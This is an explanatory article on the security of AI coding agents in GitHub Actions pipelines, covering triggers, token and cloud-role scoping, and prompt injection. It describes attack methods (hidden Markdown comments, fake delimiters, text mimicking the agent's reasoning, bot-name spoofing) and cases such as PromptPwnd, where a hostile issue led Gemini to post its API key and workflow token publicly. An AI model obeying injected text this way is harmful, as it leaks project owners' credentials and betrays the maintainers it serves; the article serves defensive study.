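# Security of AI agents with shell and cloud access in CI pipelines

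## What an AI operator in a CI pipeline is

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing software automatically each time someone changes it. A CI pipeline is the automation that does this, and in many teams it also releases the finished software. Pipelines have traditionally run scripts that the maintainers wrote beforehand. Many teams now add a step in which a language model reads whatever has just arrived in the project, decides how to respond and issues commands. An AI operator is a language-model agent that runs in a pipeline without a person approving each step and can use a shell (the command line of the machine it runs on), the project's repository tools or a cloud provider's interfaces.

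Teams use such agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes, fix failing tests and maintain documentation. For that work, an agent needs credentials and has to read text written by strangers. Both are ordinary in software development, but AI operators are a separate security topic because they combine the two in one unattended process.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made component that runs their coding agent in a pipeline on GitHub, the code-hosting service. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a code search from September 2026 that found about 30,300 workflow files (the files that configure a project's automation) that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action. About 2,200 files referred to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of these files may belong to abandoned projects or may never have run, and the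 counts do not show how many pipelines are open to attack. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study from May 2026, found 5,212 workflows with Claude Code Action, but it collected and filtered its files differently, so the two counts do not give a growth rate.

### How a pipeline runs

A repository holds a project's files and their history. On a public GitHub repository, people outside the project can normally open an issue, a message with a title and a body that is usually a bug report or a request. They can also make a copy of the repository (a fork) in their own account, change the copy and open a pull request, which is a proposal that the maintainers merge the change into the original.

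Each of these is an event that can start work in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the events that start it, the jobs it runs, and the permissions of those jobs. A job consists of steps, each of which either runs a script or calls an action, a reusable component often written by someone outside the project.

A runner is the machine that runs a job. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, though a team can also connect its own machines. The steps of a job share a runner, so each step can use the files that earlier steps left on the disk. Separate jobs run on separate machines, in parallel unless the workflow makes one wait for another. A job usually passes a short value to a later job by declaring it as an output.

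A workflow can also copy parts of the event into its steps. If the workflow file has a placeholder for an issue's title, GitHub replaces it with whatever the person who opened the issue typed. This was a known source of security holes before anyone put a language model in a pipeline.

### Whose authority a job uses

A job that only runs tests needs little authority. One that labels issues, pushes code or deploys to a server needs credentials.

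The simplest is a secret, a value such as an API key (in effect a program's password) that a maintainer stores in GitHub's settings and the workflow passes to the steps that need it. For work on the repository itself, GitHub creates a workflow token at the start of every job. This token works only in the repository that holds the workflow and expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. The workflow can restrict the token further, for example to reading code and writing to issues. To prevent workflows from setting off other workflows, GitHub doesn't start a new one in response to anything a job does with its workflow token, apart from two kinds of explicit dispatch.

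In the cloud, the job acts through a service account, a non-human identity whose credentials let software act on a repository or cloud account. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a program that authenticates as a service account can access every resource the account has permission to access. The cloud provider checks the account's permissions but has no information about why the program made the request.

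A pipeline has two main ways to log in to such an account. The older one is a permanent key, which a maintainer creates at the cloud provider and copies into a GitHub secret. The newer one is identity federation, which uses a protocol named OpenID Connect (OIDC). The job proves its identity with a signed statement, and the provider returns temporary credentials. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect*, this means nobody has to keep a copy of a cloud password in GitHub. A thief who copies a temporary credential has little time to use it. However, federation does not narrow what the job can do while it runs, which is when an agent would go wrong.

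Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything that someone could read, change or destroy with the credentials a job can reach. The blast radius is usually the most useful thing to know about an AI operator.

### What changes when a step is an agent

Labelling new issues is about the smallest task a pipeline can have, and it exists in both forms. In GitHub's tutorial version, a workflow starts when someone opens or reopens an issue, and its only step adds a label that the maintainer has set in the workflow file. The workflow token allows writing to issues in general, but the script uses it only to add that label. The wording of the issue doesn't affect what runs, so anyone can tell from the file what the workflow will do.

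An agent replaces the fixed command with a loop. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model a prompt containing the maintainers' instructions and the material to work on. The model returns text. If that text contains a tool request, such as a shell command or a file edit, the harness checks the request against its rules, carries it out and sends the result back to the model as more text. The loop repeats until the model produces a final message. The files, logs and web pages that the agent opens therefore become part of the prompt. So do instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, which the harness loads from the repository as guidance from the project's owner.

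Reviewing the workflow file reveals much less about what an agent will do than about what a fixed script will do, because the model writes its commands during the run, partly from material that did not exist at the time of the review. An agent with a needlessly broad token can also use any of the token's permissions that the harness allows, whereas a fixed script with the same token performs the same narrow task every day until someone changes the script or finds a flaw in it.

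### One run of an issue labeller

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository, and it has Codex sort the issues that arrive there. Wang and colleagues use a simplified version of this workflow as their leading example; its maintainers have acknowledged their report. A run goes like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue, and the event starts the workflow.
2. The first job calls Codex Action with a prompt. The prompt begins with the maintainers' instruction to choose labels for the issue. GitHub then fills in the issue's title and body, exactly as the stranger wrote them, and the prompt ends with a request for the answer in JSON, a simple data format.
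3. The agent does its work and ends with a final message, which the job declares as its output.
4. A second job, which has waited for the first, reads this output. An ordinary script picks out the labels and adds each of them to the issue.

The stranger's text can do harm at two places in this run. On the prompt-to-agent path, outsiders' text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools. If the agent treats a sentence in the issue as an instruction, the stranger has some influence over which commands the agent runs in the first job. On the prompt-to-script path, outsiders' text shapes a model's output, and a later script acts on that output. Here the second job does the damage while working as its author intended. This path doesn't need an agent, because a call to a model that can only return text is enough if a script trusts the answer.

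Pipelines already had a related problem called script injection, where an outsider's text contains characters that the shell parses as code. The attacker must get the syntax right. On the two newer paths, as Wang and colleagues point out, influence over meaning can be enough, so the hostile text may be a polite English sentence that passes a syntax check.

A stranger could gain less from this labeller than the simplified version suggests. In the full workflow file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the agent's job can only read the repository, while the second job, which runs no model, has permission to write to issues. The answer must be a list of text strings, and the issue number comes from GitHub's own event data, so the model cannot send the labels to another issue. A stranger who succeeds on the prompt-to-script path gets the wrong labels on an issue they opened themselves. The prompt-to-agent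 path is more worrying because it leads to an agent with a shell, on a machine where an OpenAI API key is also in use.

The labeller also shows why it is hard to restrict who can start these workflows. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, only users with write access to the repository can start the agent by default, and teams should sanitize text from issues and pull requests before it enters a prompt. The labeller overrides the default with a wildcard that lets anyone start the agent. It needs the wildcard because most of the people whose issues it sorts have no write access.

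### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text that the agent should treat as data but follows as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own command. Both attacks rely on trusted and untrusted text being combined in one string. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into saying something that its maker forbids. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor. In a pipeline, however, prompt injection puts the team's own credentials at risk.

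The cause is that instructions, issue contents and file contents all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes). Willison wrote in June 2025 that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Isbarov and colleagues observed in 2026 that the leading models increasingly resist instructions in the body of an issue or pull request. Any one attempt is therefore less likely to succeed, but an outsider whose first wording fails can open another issue with different wording.

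A successful injection is harmful because of the agent's authority, a problem that computer security has long studied as the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable code) kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

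Hardy finds no error in the compiler's code, which was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the permission. He attributes the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters", carries some authority from each and has no way to keep the two apart. An AI operator is in much the same position. It acts on a stranger's material with the maintainers' credentials, and a shell command does not show whose request it carries out. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because Tymshare's user could supply only a single file name, whereas a stranger's text can influence how the agent uses every tool it has.

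Hardy's remedy was for users to pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so the compiler would write the user's output with the user's authority alone. Pipelines have no full equivalent; the closest is a separate job with its own, narrower token, as in OpenAI's labeller.

The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Isbarov and colleagues find all three in CI agents, which read outsiders' contributions, hold a workflow token and can post public comments. The trifecta is a good first test of a design, because removing any one property prevents this kind of theft. Isbarov and colleagues also call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks, which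 seems too broad, because untrusted content and permission to change something are enough for sabotage. For example, an agent can approve a malicious pull request without using or leaking private data.

### What is at stake, and where harm comes from

The assets to protect are the code, the credentials, the releases and the cloud resources. In a public project the code isn't secret, but its integrity still matters. Releases deserve particular care because a tampered package affects everyone who installs it, including people who may never have heard of the pipeline that built it. Cloud resources include customers' data and running servers, and an attacker who misuses them can also run up the bill.

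A trust boundary is a line that material should not cross without a check. Isbarov and colleagues call the boundary between the maintainers' instructions and outside content critical. A pipeline with an AI operator has several more. One separates files that the maintainers have merged from files in a pull request that nobody has accepted yet. Another separates the model's answer from scripts, which should not receive it unchecked. A third separates the agent's process from nearby credentials on the runner that it may not need to see. There are also boundaries between the runner and the later jobs, and between the runner and the cloud account.

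Harm can start with an outsider who can only post text. Wang and colleagues and Isbarov and colleagues both study an attacker who can open issues and pull requests or write comments, but cannot change the workflows on the project's main branch or read its secrets. Both groups assume that GitHub, the runners and the model's provider are trustworthy. Isbarov and colleagues study only agents that start without a maintainer's approval. If a maintainer has to approve each run, they can stop an attack by refusing, but the contributor then gets no automatic review. Approving the run leaves the project exposed.

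An attacker who has compromised a dependency or a contributor's account starts with more access than an outsider. A dependency, which is a third-party package that the project uses, may execute code on the runner during an ordinary build, and its comments and documentation may enter the agent's prompt. An attacker using a contributor's account passes any check on who may start the agent. Neither study gives its attacker this kind of access, so their results are little help in estimating how often such attacks would succeed.

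The team's own configuration is also a source of harm. Someone copies an example workflow that contains a wildcard, or gives a job a cloud role that covers production because the narrower role took too long to set up. The mistake has no immediate effect, but it determines how far any later problem spreads, regardless of who causes it.

Even with benign input and a sensible configuration, the agent itself can misread its task, delete the wrong resource or take a step that nobody requested. A filter for hostile text will not catch these mistakes, but limiting the job's credentials works as well against them as it does against an attacker.

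## Misconfigured triggers, permissions and cloud roles

Maintainers settle much of an AI agent's security before the model reads any input. They choose which event starts the agent, who may trigger that event, which tools the agent gets and what permissions its workflow token has. If the job uses cloud resources, a trust rule at the cloud provider determines which jobs may use which role. Unsafe settings rarely produce error messages, so they can go unnoticed for years.

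### The event that starts the run

GitHub has two main events for pull requests, which differ in whose workflow file runs and with which credentials. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that with `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, a trial merge of the proposed change into the project. When the pull request comes from a fork, a stranger controls that file, so GitHub gives the run a read-only workflow token and withholds all other secrets. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the file from the project's default branch, which a stranger cannot change, so it provides the secrets and a token that can write.

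| Event | Who can cause it in a public repository | Workflow file that runs | Secrets if an outsider causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | Anyone, from a fork | The pull request's version | No |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone, from a fork | The default branch's version | Yes |
| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Anyone with a GitHub account | The default branch's version | Yes |
| `push` | People with write access | The pushed version | Outsiders cannot cause it |

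An AI reviewer often can't work on outsiders' contributions under `pull_request`, because the API key it needs to call its model is normally a stored secret that these runs don't receive. A maintainer who wants every contribution reviewed automatically therefore has a reason to use `pull_request_target` or a comment event instead.

*The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a review of popular AI actions by the cloud-security company Wiz, counts comments on a pull request's code among the events that give outsiders access to secrets. GitHub contradicts this for forks, listing that event under the same restrictions as `pull_request`. GitHub's account is more reliable here because it describes GitHub's own product.

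A safe use of `pull_request_target` does not use the contributor's code. In a sample workflow from RunsOn, which sells runners, a fixed script labels pull requests based on the files they change. Its token can read the code and write to pull requests. The script gets the list of changed files from GitHub and its labelling rules from the default branch, so the contributor can't change the rules or the script.

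In the unsafe version, the workflow downloads ("checks out") the contributor's files and then builds or tests them, so build scripts from the fork run with access to the project's secrets. Security engineers call this a pwn request. GitHub points out that the download alone executes nothing, so a workflow stays safe as long as its later steps treat the files only as data. An agent with a general shell can break that condition if it decides to run the contributor's tests as part of its review.

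Attackers look for this mistake across many projects at once. In March and April 2026, someone used six accounts to send projects more than 500 malicious pull requests aimed at `pull_request_target`. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃* (三木, 2026) cites Wiz's finding that fewer than 10 per cent succeeded, which could still mean almost 50 successes. Most of the targeted projects had taken precautions and were not harmed.

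GitHub has restricted the `pull_request_target` event several times. Until December 2025, an attacker could aim a pull request at an old branch that still contained a vulnerable workflow. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes the fix, which is to always use the workflow from the default branch. Since June 2026, GitHub's standard checkout action has refused to fetch a fork's code in these privileged runs unless the workflow explicitly opts out (GitHub, 2026). This restriction does not cover code that a script fetches by other means, or runs that a comment starts. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces the largest change, which will block the event in public repositories unless a policy allows it. Private repositories are unaffected.

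The block does not affect an agent that starts when someone opens an issue. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change that does cover runs started by comments and other events that strangers can cause. These runs can no longer write to the default branch's cache, which stores files that later runs reuse.

### Who may start the agent

Since anyone can open an issue, any check on who triggered a run has to come from the action, the workflow or a central policy. Claude Code Action and Codex Action have a built-in check, and Wiz found that by default both run only for people and bots with write access to the repository. Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own `actions/ai-inference`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, had no such check. Workflows that use those actions need their own condition, such as requiring a commenter to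 be an owner, member or collaborator.

Two actions therefore use the safe setting by default, while the others require an extra condition. The unsafe setting, the wildcard from OpenAI's issue labeller, exposes the agent's tools and credentials to any GitHub user.

Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions from the "AI-assisted" category of GitHub's marketplace and from their own searches, and found caller controls in only 21, or 2 per cent. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks from this figure. Excluding the 301 actions that don't use a language model raises the share to about 3 per cent. Claude Code Action and Codex Action, which both have caller controls, together appear about 5,700 times in the study's 13,392 workflows. A large part of actual use therefore has these controls available, although maintainers can switch them off.

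The risk of settings that admit bots is harder to notice than that of a wildcard that admits any person. A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on GitHub. Anyone can register one and use it to open issues in public repositories whose owners never installed it. Wiz read the code of both actions and found that, once a maintainer had allowed all bots, the actions checked only whether the caller's name had the ending that marks a bot, so an attacker could pass by registering an app. Allowing one bot by name was also unsafe if nobody had registered that name, because an attacker could register it.

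Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, presents a confused-deputy problem. Several popular projects allow it to start Claude Code Action. Wiz showed that an outsider can prompt Dependabot to act on the outsider's own pull request. GitHub then correctly records Dependabot as the actor because it was the last program to act, and the check lets the run through even though the outsider caused it. After Wiz's report, OpenAI added a more selective setting for bots and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that the bots a maintainer allows don't need write access.

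GitHub (2026) has introduced central rules that let administrators grant write access and the right to start workflows separately. These rules can also override a careless workflow file, which no setting inside the file can do.

### Tools and the workflow token

An agent's tools determine how directly it can act on a bad decision, and Wiz's review found that the default tools differ considerably. By default, Gemini CLI Action could write files, push commits, open pull requests and fork repositories, and had limited use of the shell. Claude Code Action could write files and push commits, but could run only Git commands in the shell. Codex Action could change files only in the job's working directory and ran shell commands in a sandbox. The plain model call in `actions/ai-inference` had none of these tools, although a maintainer could connect some through the Model Context Protocol, a standard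 for linking models to other software.

An agent that sorts issues can safely be given tools to read an issue and propose a label from a fixed set. Giving it a general shell is unsafe because the agent can then run any program on the runner and use every permission in the workflow token. Maintainers tend to grant the shell so they don't have to work out in advance which commands a task will need.

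The workflow token's permissions are a second limit on the agent. A maintainer sets them in the workflow's `permissions` block, and GitHub enforces them regardless of what the agent tries to do. For an agent that sorts issues, the safe setting is read-only access for the agent's own job, as in OpenAI's labeller. A blanket write permission is unsafe because it lets the agent push code or change pull requests, which labelling doesn't require. Omitting the block has the same effect if the repository's default token can write.

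Excess permissions were common long before agents. Wang and colleagues cite *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev and colleagues, 2022), which found them to be widespread. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) counted 102,235 repositories behind Python packages with at least one workflow whose file grants excess permissions, and 7,025 with dangerous triggers. Both numbers are upper bounds because the count relies on workflow files alone, and a repository may have a read-only default or a required reviewer that the files don't show.

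Even a well-chosen token grants broad access, because permission to write to issues covers every issue in the repository. Wang and colleagues found a resulting flaw in an official example for Gemini CLI Action. The model received a batch of new issues and returned pairs of issue numbers and labels, which a script then applied. The script checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to the batch. A stranger's issue could therefore lead the model to return the number of a different issue or pull request, which the script would relabel. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant before Google corrected it.

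GitHub (2026) acknowledges in its security roadmap that secrets are hard to use safely because they are scoped to a whole repository or organization, and it plans to narrow their scope.

### A cloud role that accepts any branch

Suppose a company, `example-org`, keeps the code for its online shop in a repository named `shop`. A deployment job releases the software to Amazon Web Services (AWS) using a role, which is a set of cloud permissions that a job can take on temporarily. This role can replace the code on the live servers and read the customer database. The same repository has an agent that answers new issues.

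When a job presents its signed statement from GitHub, AWS verifies the signature and then compares the statement's claims with the conditions in the role's trust rule, as trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* describes. The audience claim, which names the intended recipient, restricts little because AWS customers generally use the same value. The real restriction is the subject claim, which consists of the repository's name followed by a context.

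According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, that context is the job's environment if it names one. An environment is a deployment target in GitHub's settings, such as "production", with its own secrets and access rules. If the job doesn't name an environment, the context is `pull_request` for a pull request event and the branch or tag for any other event.

The company's trust rule accepts the subject `repo:example-org/shop:*`, in which the asterisk matches any context. *GitHub OIDC to AWS*, from trackr.live, describes a rule of this form as a mistake that keeps reaching production systems. The next table compares the company's rule with two narrower ones.

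| Job in the `shop` repository | Context in its subject | Rule: any context | Rule: main branch | Rule: environment "production" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment that names the environment | `environment:production` | Accepted | Refused | Accepted |
| Deployment from main without an environment | `ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Agent that answers a new issue | `ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
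| Job on a contributor's unreviewed branch | That branch's name | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Test of a pull request from inside the repository | `pull_request` | Accepted | Refused | Refused |

The wildcard gives production access to everyone who can push a branch. A contributor, or someone who has stolen a contributor's password, can push a new branch with a workflow file that requests the role. GitHub runs the file from that branch without a merge, so a rule requiring two reviewers for every change to main doesn't prevent the attack.

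Restricting the rule to the main branch stops this attack, but the agent's job still satisfies the rule. GitHub runs issue workflows from the default branch, so the agent's job has the same subject as an ordinary deployment job. If the agent's job has permission to request a signed statement, an attacker who steers the agent can make it log in to the deployment role, even though no unreviewed code has run.

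The environment rule separates the two jobs as long as the agent's job does not name the environment. But the subject claim then no longer contains the branch, so a contributor could name "production" in a workflow on any branch. The company has to close that gap in the environment's settings by restricting its branches or requiring a reviewer. According to *AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation* (Akaike, 2026), AWS can now also check other GitHub claims separately, which makes it easier to require both a particular environment and a particular branch.

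It is better to give the agent a separate role. If the agent only needs build logs from the cloud, its role should permit reading those logs and nothing else. An agent that has no cloud work should not have permission to request a signed statement.

trackr.live's *The Missing sub Condition* describes trust rules that check the audience but not the subject. These rules admit a job from any GitHub repository whose owner knows the role's identifier. AWS moved to block such rules in early 2026.

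Even an exact repository name is unsafe if its owner gives it up and a stranger registers it. GitHub (2026) therefore adds permanent ID numbers to the subject for repositories created after 15 July 2026, while most older ones must opt in. The first version joined the name and number with a hyphen, and BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* identified a flaw in that format. GitHub now uses the @ sign, which cannot occur in a user or repository name.

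Even with a correct trust rule, an agent in the same job can read the resulting credentials, because the standard login actions for the large clouds leave them in files on the runner. In a test by Wiz, a workflow logged in to Google Cloud to access Gemini, then had it process a new issue. The issue, worded as routine housekeeping, led Gemini to print the contents of the credential file in the workflow log. Wiz reports that models are less likely to reveal GitHub's own secrets than the contents of such files.

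Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, recognized the credentials in a similar test, but it had to open the file to do so. The maintainer had enabled full output, so the log recorded what the model read. Newer models may be more careful, but full output remains unsafe in a public repository however well the model behaves.

### How many workflows leave the path open

Wang and colleagues offer the broadest measurement of these mistakes so far. Their program, TaintAWI, applies taint analysis, an established method that marks every value an attacker can influence and follows it through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. It works from the workflow files and does not run them:

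1. A language model reads the interface and documentation of each action and records which inputs become prompts, which outputs the model writes, whether the action has tools and whether it can check its caller. The authors reviewed a random 100 of these records by hand and agreed with 95.9 per cent of the entries. They checked the most widely used actions completely.
2. For each workflow, TaintAWI builds a graph. Its nodes are values and steps, and its edges show where one value can flow into another, including from job to job.
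3. It marks the fields that outsiders can write, such as an issue's title, as tainted and spreads the mark along the edges.
4. If the mark reaches the prompt of an action with tools, TaintAWI records a prompt-to-agent path.
5. If the mark reaches the prompt of any model, TaintAWI also marks everything that model returns. It records a prompt-to-script path when a marked answer reaches an operation that can change something, such as a command that edits an issue.
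6. It discards a path if an effective check keeps outsiders from starting the model. A wildcard does not count as a check. Neither does a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions.

TaintAWI differs from older analysers in its fifth step, which treats the model's whole answer as tainted. Older analysers stop tracking tainted data at the model because no text is copied from the prompt to the answer. TaintAWI's approach is deliberately pessimistic, since a model may well ignore the hostile text.

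Of the 13,392 workflows, 881 contained a risky path. An effective check guarded 362, and TaintAWI reported the other 519. The researchers then reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable. Of those, 153 had already been reported by others but were still unfixed, and the other 343 were previously unknown.

"Exploitable" here means that the authors judged that an outsider under their threat model could get text to the dangerous point without meeting an effective check. They did not attack the 496 live projects, and whether a current model would follow the text is a separate question. The 95.6 per cent precision they report is thus the rate at which they agreed with their own tool. The maintainers' responses are a more independent check, but a small one. Maintainers had responded in 26 cases when the paper was written, and had accepted or fixed the flaw in 24 of them.

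The comparison with four existing tools favors TaintAWI, because all 496 cases come from its own reports and none of the other tools had rules for prompt-to-script paths. The best of them found 78 of the 496 cases. On the 103 prompt-to-agent paths, where the comparison is fairer, the best of the other tools found 78. It also raised 2,079 alerts, four times as many as TaintAWI. A sample of 400 alerts raised only by the other tools included 13 real flaws that TaintAWI had missed, so the true total is probably above 496.

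Most of the confirmed cases do not involve an AI operator. In 393 of them, the action is `actions/ai-inference`, which calls a model without tools by default. The number of confirmed cases per workflow varies widely between actions.

| Action | Can check its caller | Workflows in the sample | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
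| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| `actions/ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |

The pattern is consistent with a built-in caller check preventing most of these mistakes. Among the 881 risky workflows, 335 had an effective check built into the action, and only 56 had one that the workflow's author wrote. The table does not prove this, because teams use the actions for different jobs. Many use `actions/ai-inference` to summarize strangers' issues, while coding agents are often used by the project's own developers.

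Copying also inflates the count, because 93 of the 519 reported workflows share one design error from a GitHub template. The template, part of GitHub's official collection of starter workflows, summarized each new issue with `actions/ai-inference` and posted the result as a comment. It pasted the model's answer directly into a shell command, so a stray quotation mark in the answer could end the quoted text and make the shell run the rest as commands. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the 93 workflows still had the old version, which left each of those projects at risk.

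The relevant figure for AI operators in the strict sense is the 103 prompt-to-agent paths, or about 0.8 per cent of the workflows studied. This count gives little indication of how severe any one path is, since a path may lead to a read-only agent or to one with a deployment key. An analysis of workflow files also cannot trace text that an agent fetches during the run. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only an issue's number in the prompt and let the agent retrieve the text with a restricted command. This initially separates a stranger's words from the maintainers' instructions, but the model still receives them as the result of a tool call.

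## Text from outsiders that the agent obeys

An agent may follow instructions in a stranger's text, whether the workflow pastes the text into the prompt or the agent fetches it with a tool. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the agent will find it instead of talking to the agent directly. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, but programmers have a reliable fix for it and have none for prompt injection.

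### Why quoting the text does not contain it

The fix for databases is the parameterised query. A program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the outsider's value, and sends the value separately. The database determines the command's structure without using the value. If someone fills the name field with a command to delete a table, the database searches for a customer with that name. This works for every value, so nobody has to recognise the hostile ones.

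A language model does not fix the structure of its input before processing the data in it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Quotation marks around an issue filed by an outsider are part of that text too.

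Harnesses label the maintainers' instructions and the results of tool calls with markers, and they can stop outsiders from forging these markers. Developers train the model to give the maintainers' instructions priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, so it may apply it on most inputs and still fail on an unusual one.

An agent's work makes it harder to separate instructions from data, because the text it handles often contains legitimate instructions. A good bug report often includes steps to reproduce the fault, and a good review comment describes a change to make. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but an agent has to interpret an issue and act on some of it. Which parts it should act on depends on what the maintainers want.

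Quotation marks or tags around an outsider's text, and warnings to ignore instructions inside it, can influence the model but can't guarantee that it ignores those instructions. An attacker can write a closing tag and continue with a fake message from the maintainers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed attacks from a public competition and found fake syntax and delimiters among the three most successful strategies against both Claude and GPT models. The most successful strategy overall was text that imitated the agent's own reasoning.

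Marking outsiders' text is still worthwhile. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. He is more sceptical of filters for known hostile phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler by changing how it received its permissions, but David C sees no equivalent repair for a model and thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He advises teams to assume that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly. His argument shows that no model is guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but only tests can measure how often a good model fails.

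### Who can write what the agent reads

In a public repository, strangers can write most of the text an agent reads. The places where they can add text differ in who can write to them and how much of the text a maintainer is likely to see.

| What the agent reads | Who can write it | What a maintainer is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Anyone with a GitHub account | The displayed text, without hidden comments |
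| Titles and descriptions of pull requests | Anyone with a GitHub account, from a fork | The displayed text, without hidden comments |
| Comments on issues and pull requests | Normally anyone with a GitHub account | The displayed text, without hidden comments |
| Commit messages | Whoever made the commits, including a fork's owner | Often only the first line |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Usually nothing |
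| Logs and alerts | Anyone whose input the running software records | Usually nothing until something breaks |
| Tickets | Staff, and customers if a support form creates tickets | The displayed text |

Outsiders can also reach the agent through files in a pull request. The harness may load some of these files as if they were the owner's guidance. Isbarov and colleagues compared this route directly with pull request text.

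Issues, pull requests and comments use Markdown, a formatting language whose source can contain hidden comments. These don't appear on the displayed page, but a program that requests the source receives them. A maintainer can therefore read an issue and approve the agent's run without seeing the hostile part. The problem also occurs outside GitHub. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and pipelines, can lead a coding agent to access sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

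Checking who started the agent does not help if someone else wrote the text the agent reads. When a maintainer asks the agent to review a stranger's pull request, the run passes the check because a maintainer started it, and the agent then reads the stranger's description and commit messages. The same problem affects an agent that runs on a schedule and reads whatever has arrived overnight.

Operations agents, which investigate failures in running systems, can be exposed to outsiders' instructions even if the repository is private. A web server usually logs the URL each visitor requested and the browser's user-agent string, and visitors can put any text in either field. If an alert later starts an agent that reads the log, the agent will read that text too. The visitor needs no GitHub account and may not know that the agent exists. The run's recorded trigger is the team's own monitoring system.

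*Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, a staff guide from the UK's environment department (Defra), warns that someone could hide instructions in a bug report or work item and that an AI reading it might carry them out, for instance by deleting a repository. The warning does not describe a test or an incident.

### PromptPwnd: an issue that published the job's keys

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes a pattern that the security company Aikido found in workflows on the code-hosting services GitHub and GitLab. The workflow puts an outsider's text into a prompt, the agent has tools that can change the repository, and the job holds credentials worth stealing. The main example comes from Google's repository for Gemini CLI.

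The workflow in that repository asked Gemini to sort new issues. It stored each issue's title and body in environment variables and put them in quotation marks in the prompt. Environment variables are a standard protection against script injection because the shell does not parse their contents as code, but the model still read the contents, so they did not protect against prompt injection.

Aikido tested the workflow in a private copy of the repository with test credentials. The hostile issue began with a complaint about a login button, followed by text written to look like an addition to the project's instruction file. Gemini followed that text and wrote the Gemini API key and the workflow token into the body of the issue. Daelman says the same method could also have exposed the job's Google Cloud access token.

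The agent had no general shell and could only print text and view, edit or comment on issues. Those permissions are reasonable for sorting issues, but in a public repository, an agent that can edit an issue can publish anything it can read. Limiting the agent's commands was not enough while it could access the job's keys. The Comment and Control attacks, which also targeted credentials on the runner, exploited the same weakness.

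Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. The experiment showed that a real workflow was open to attack, but no real Google key leaked.

Aikido's broader claims are harder to check. Daelman writes that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but he doesn't name them, and Aikido sells a scanner that looks for it. The 103 prompt-to-agent paths that Wang and colleagues later confirmed are better evidence that the problem is widespread.

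Daelman also writes that if a workflow lets anyone start Claude Code Action, an attacker can almost always obtain a privileged workflow token, even when the agent fetches the issue itself. He doesn't say how many trials support this. If he is right, Wang and colleagues' advice to put only an issue's number in the prompt gives little protection by itself.

### GitLost: a public issue that exposed a private repository

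GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, turns a team's ordinary-language description of a workflow into a standard workflow file, and an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot does the work. In July 2026, Levi, of the security company Noma, showed in *GitLost* how an outsider could use such an agent to read an organization's private code.

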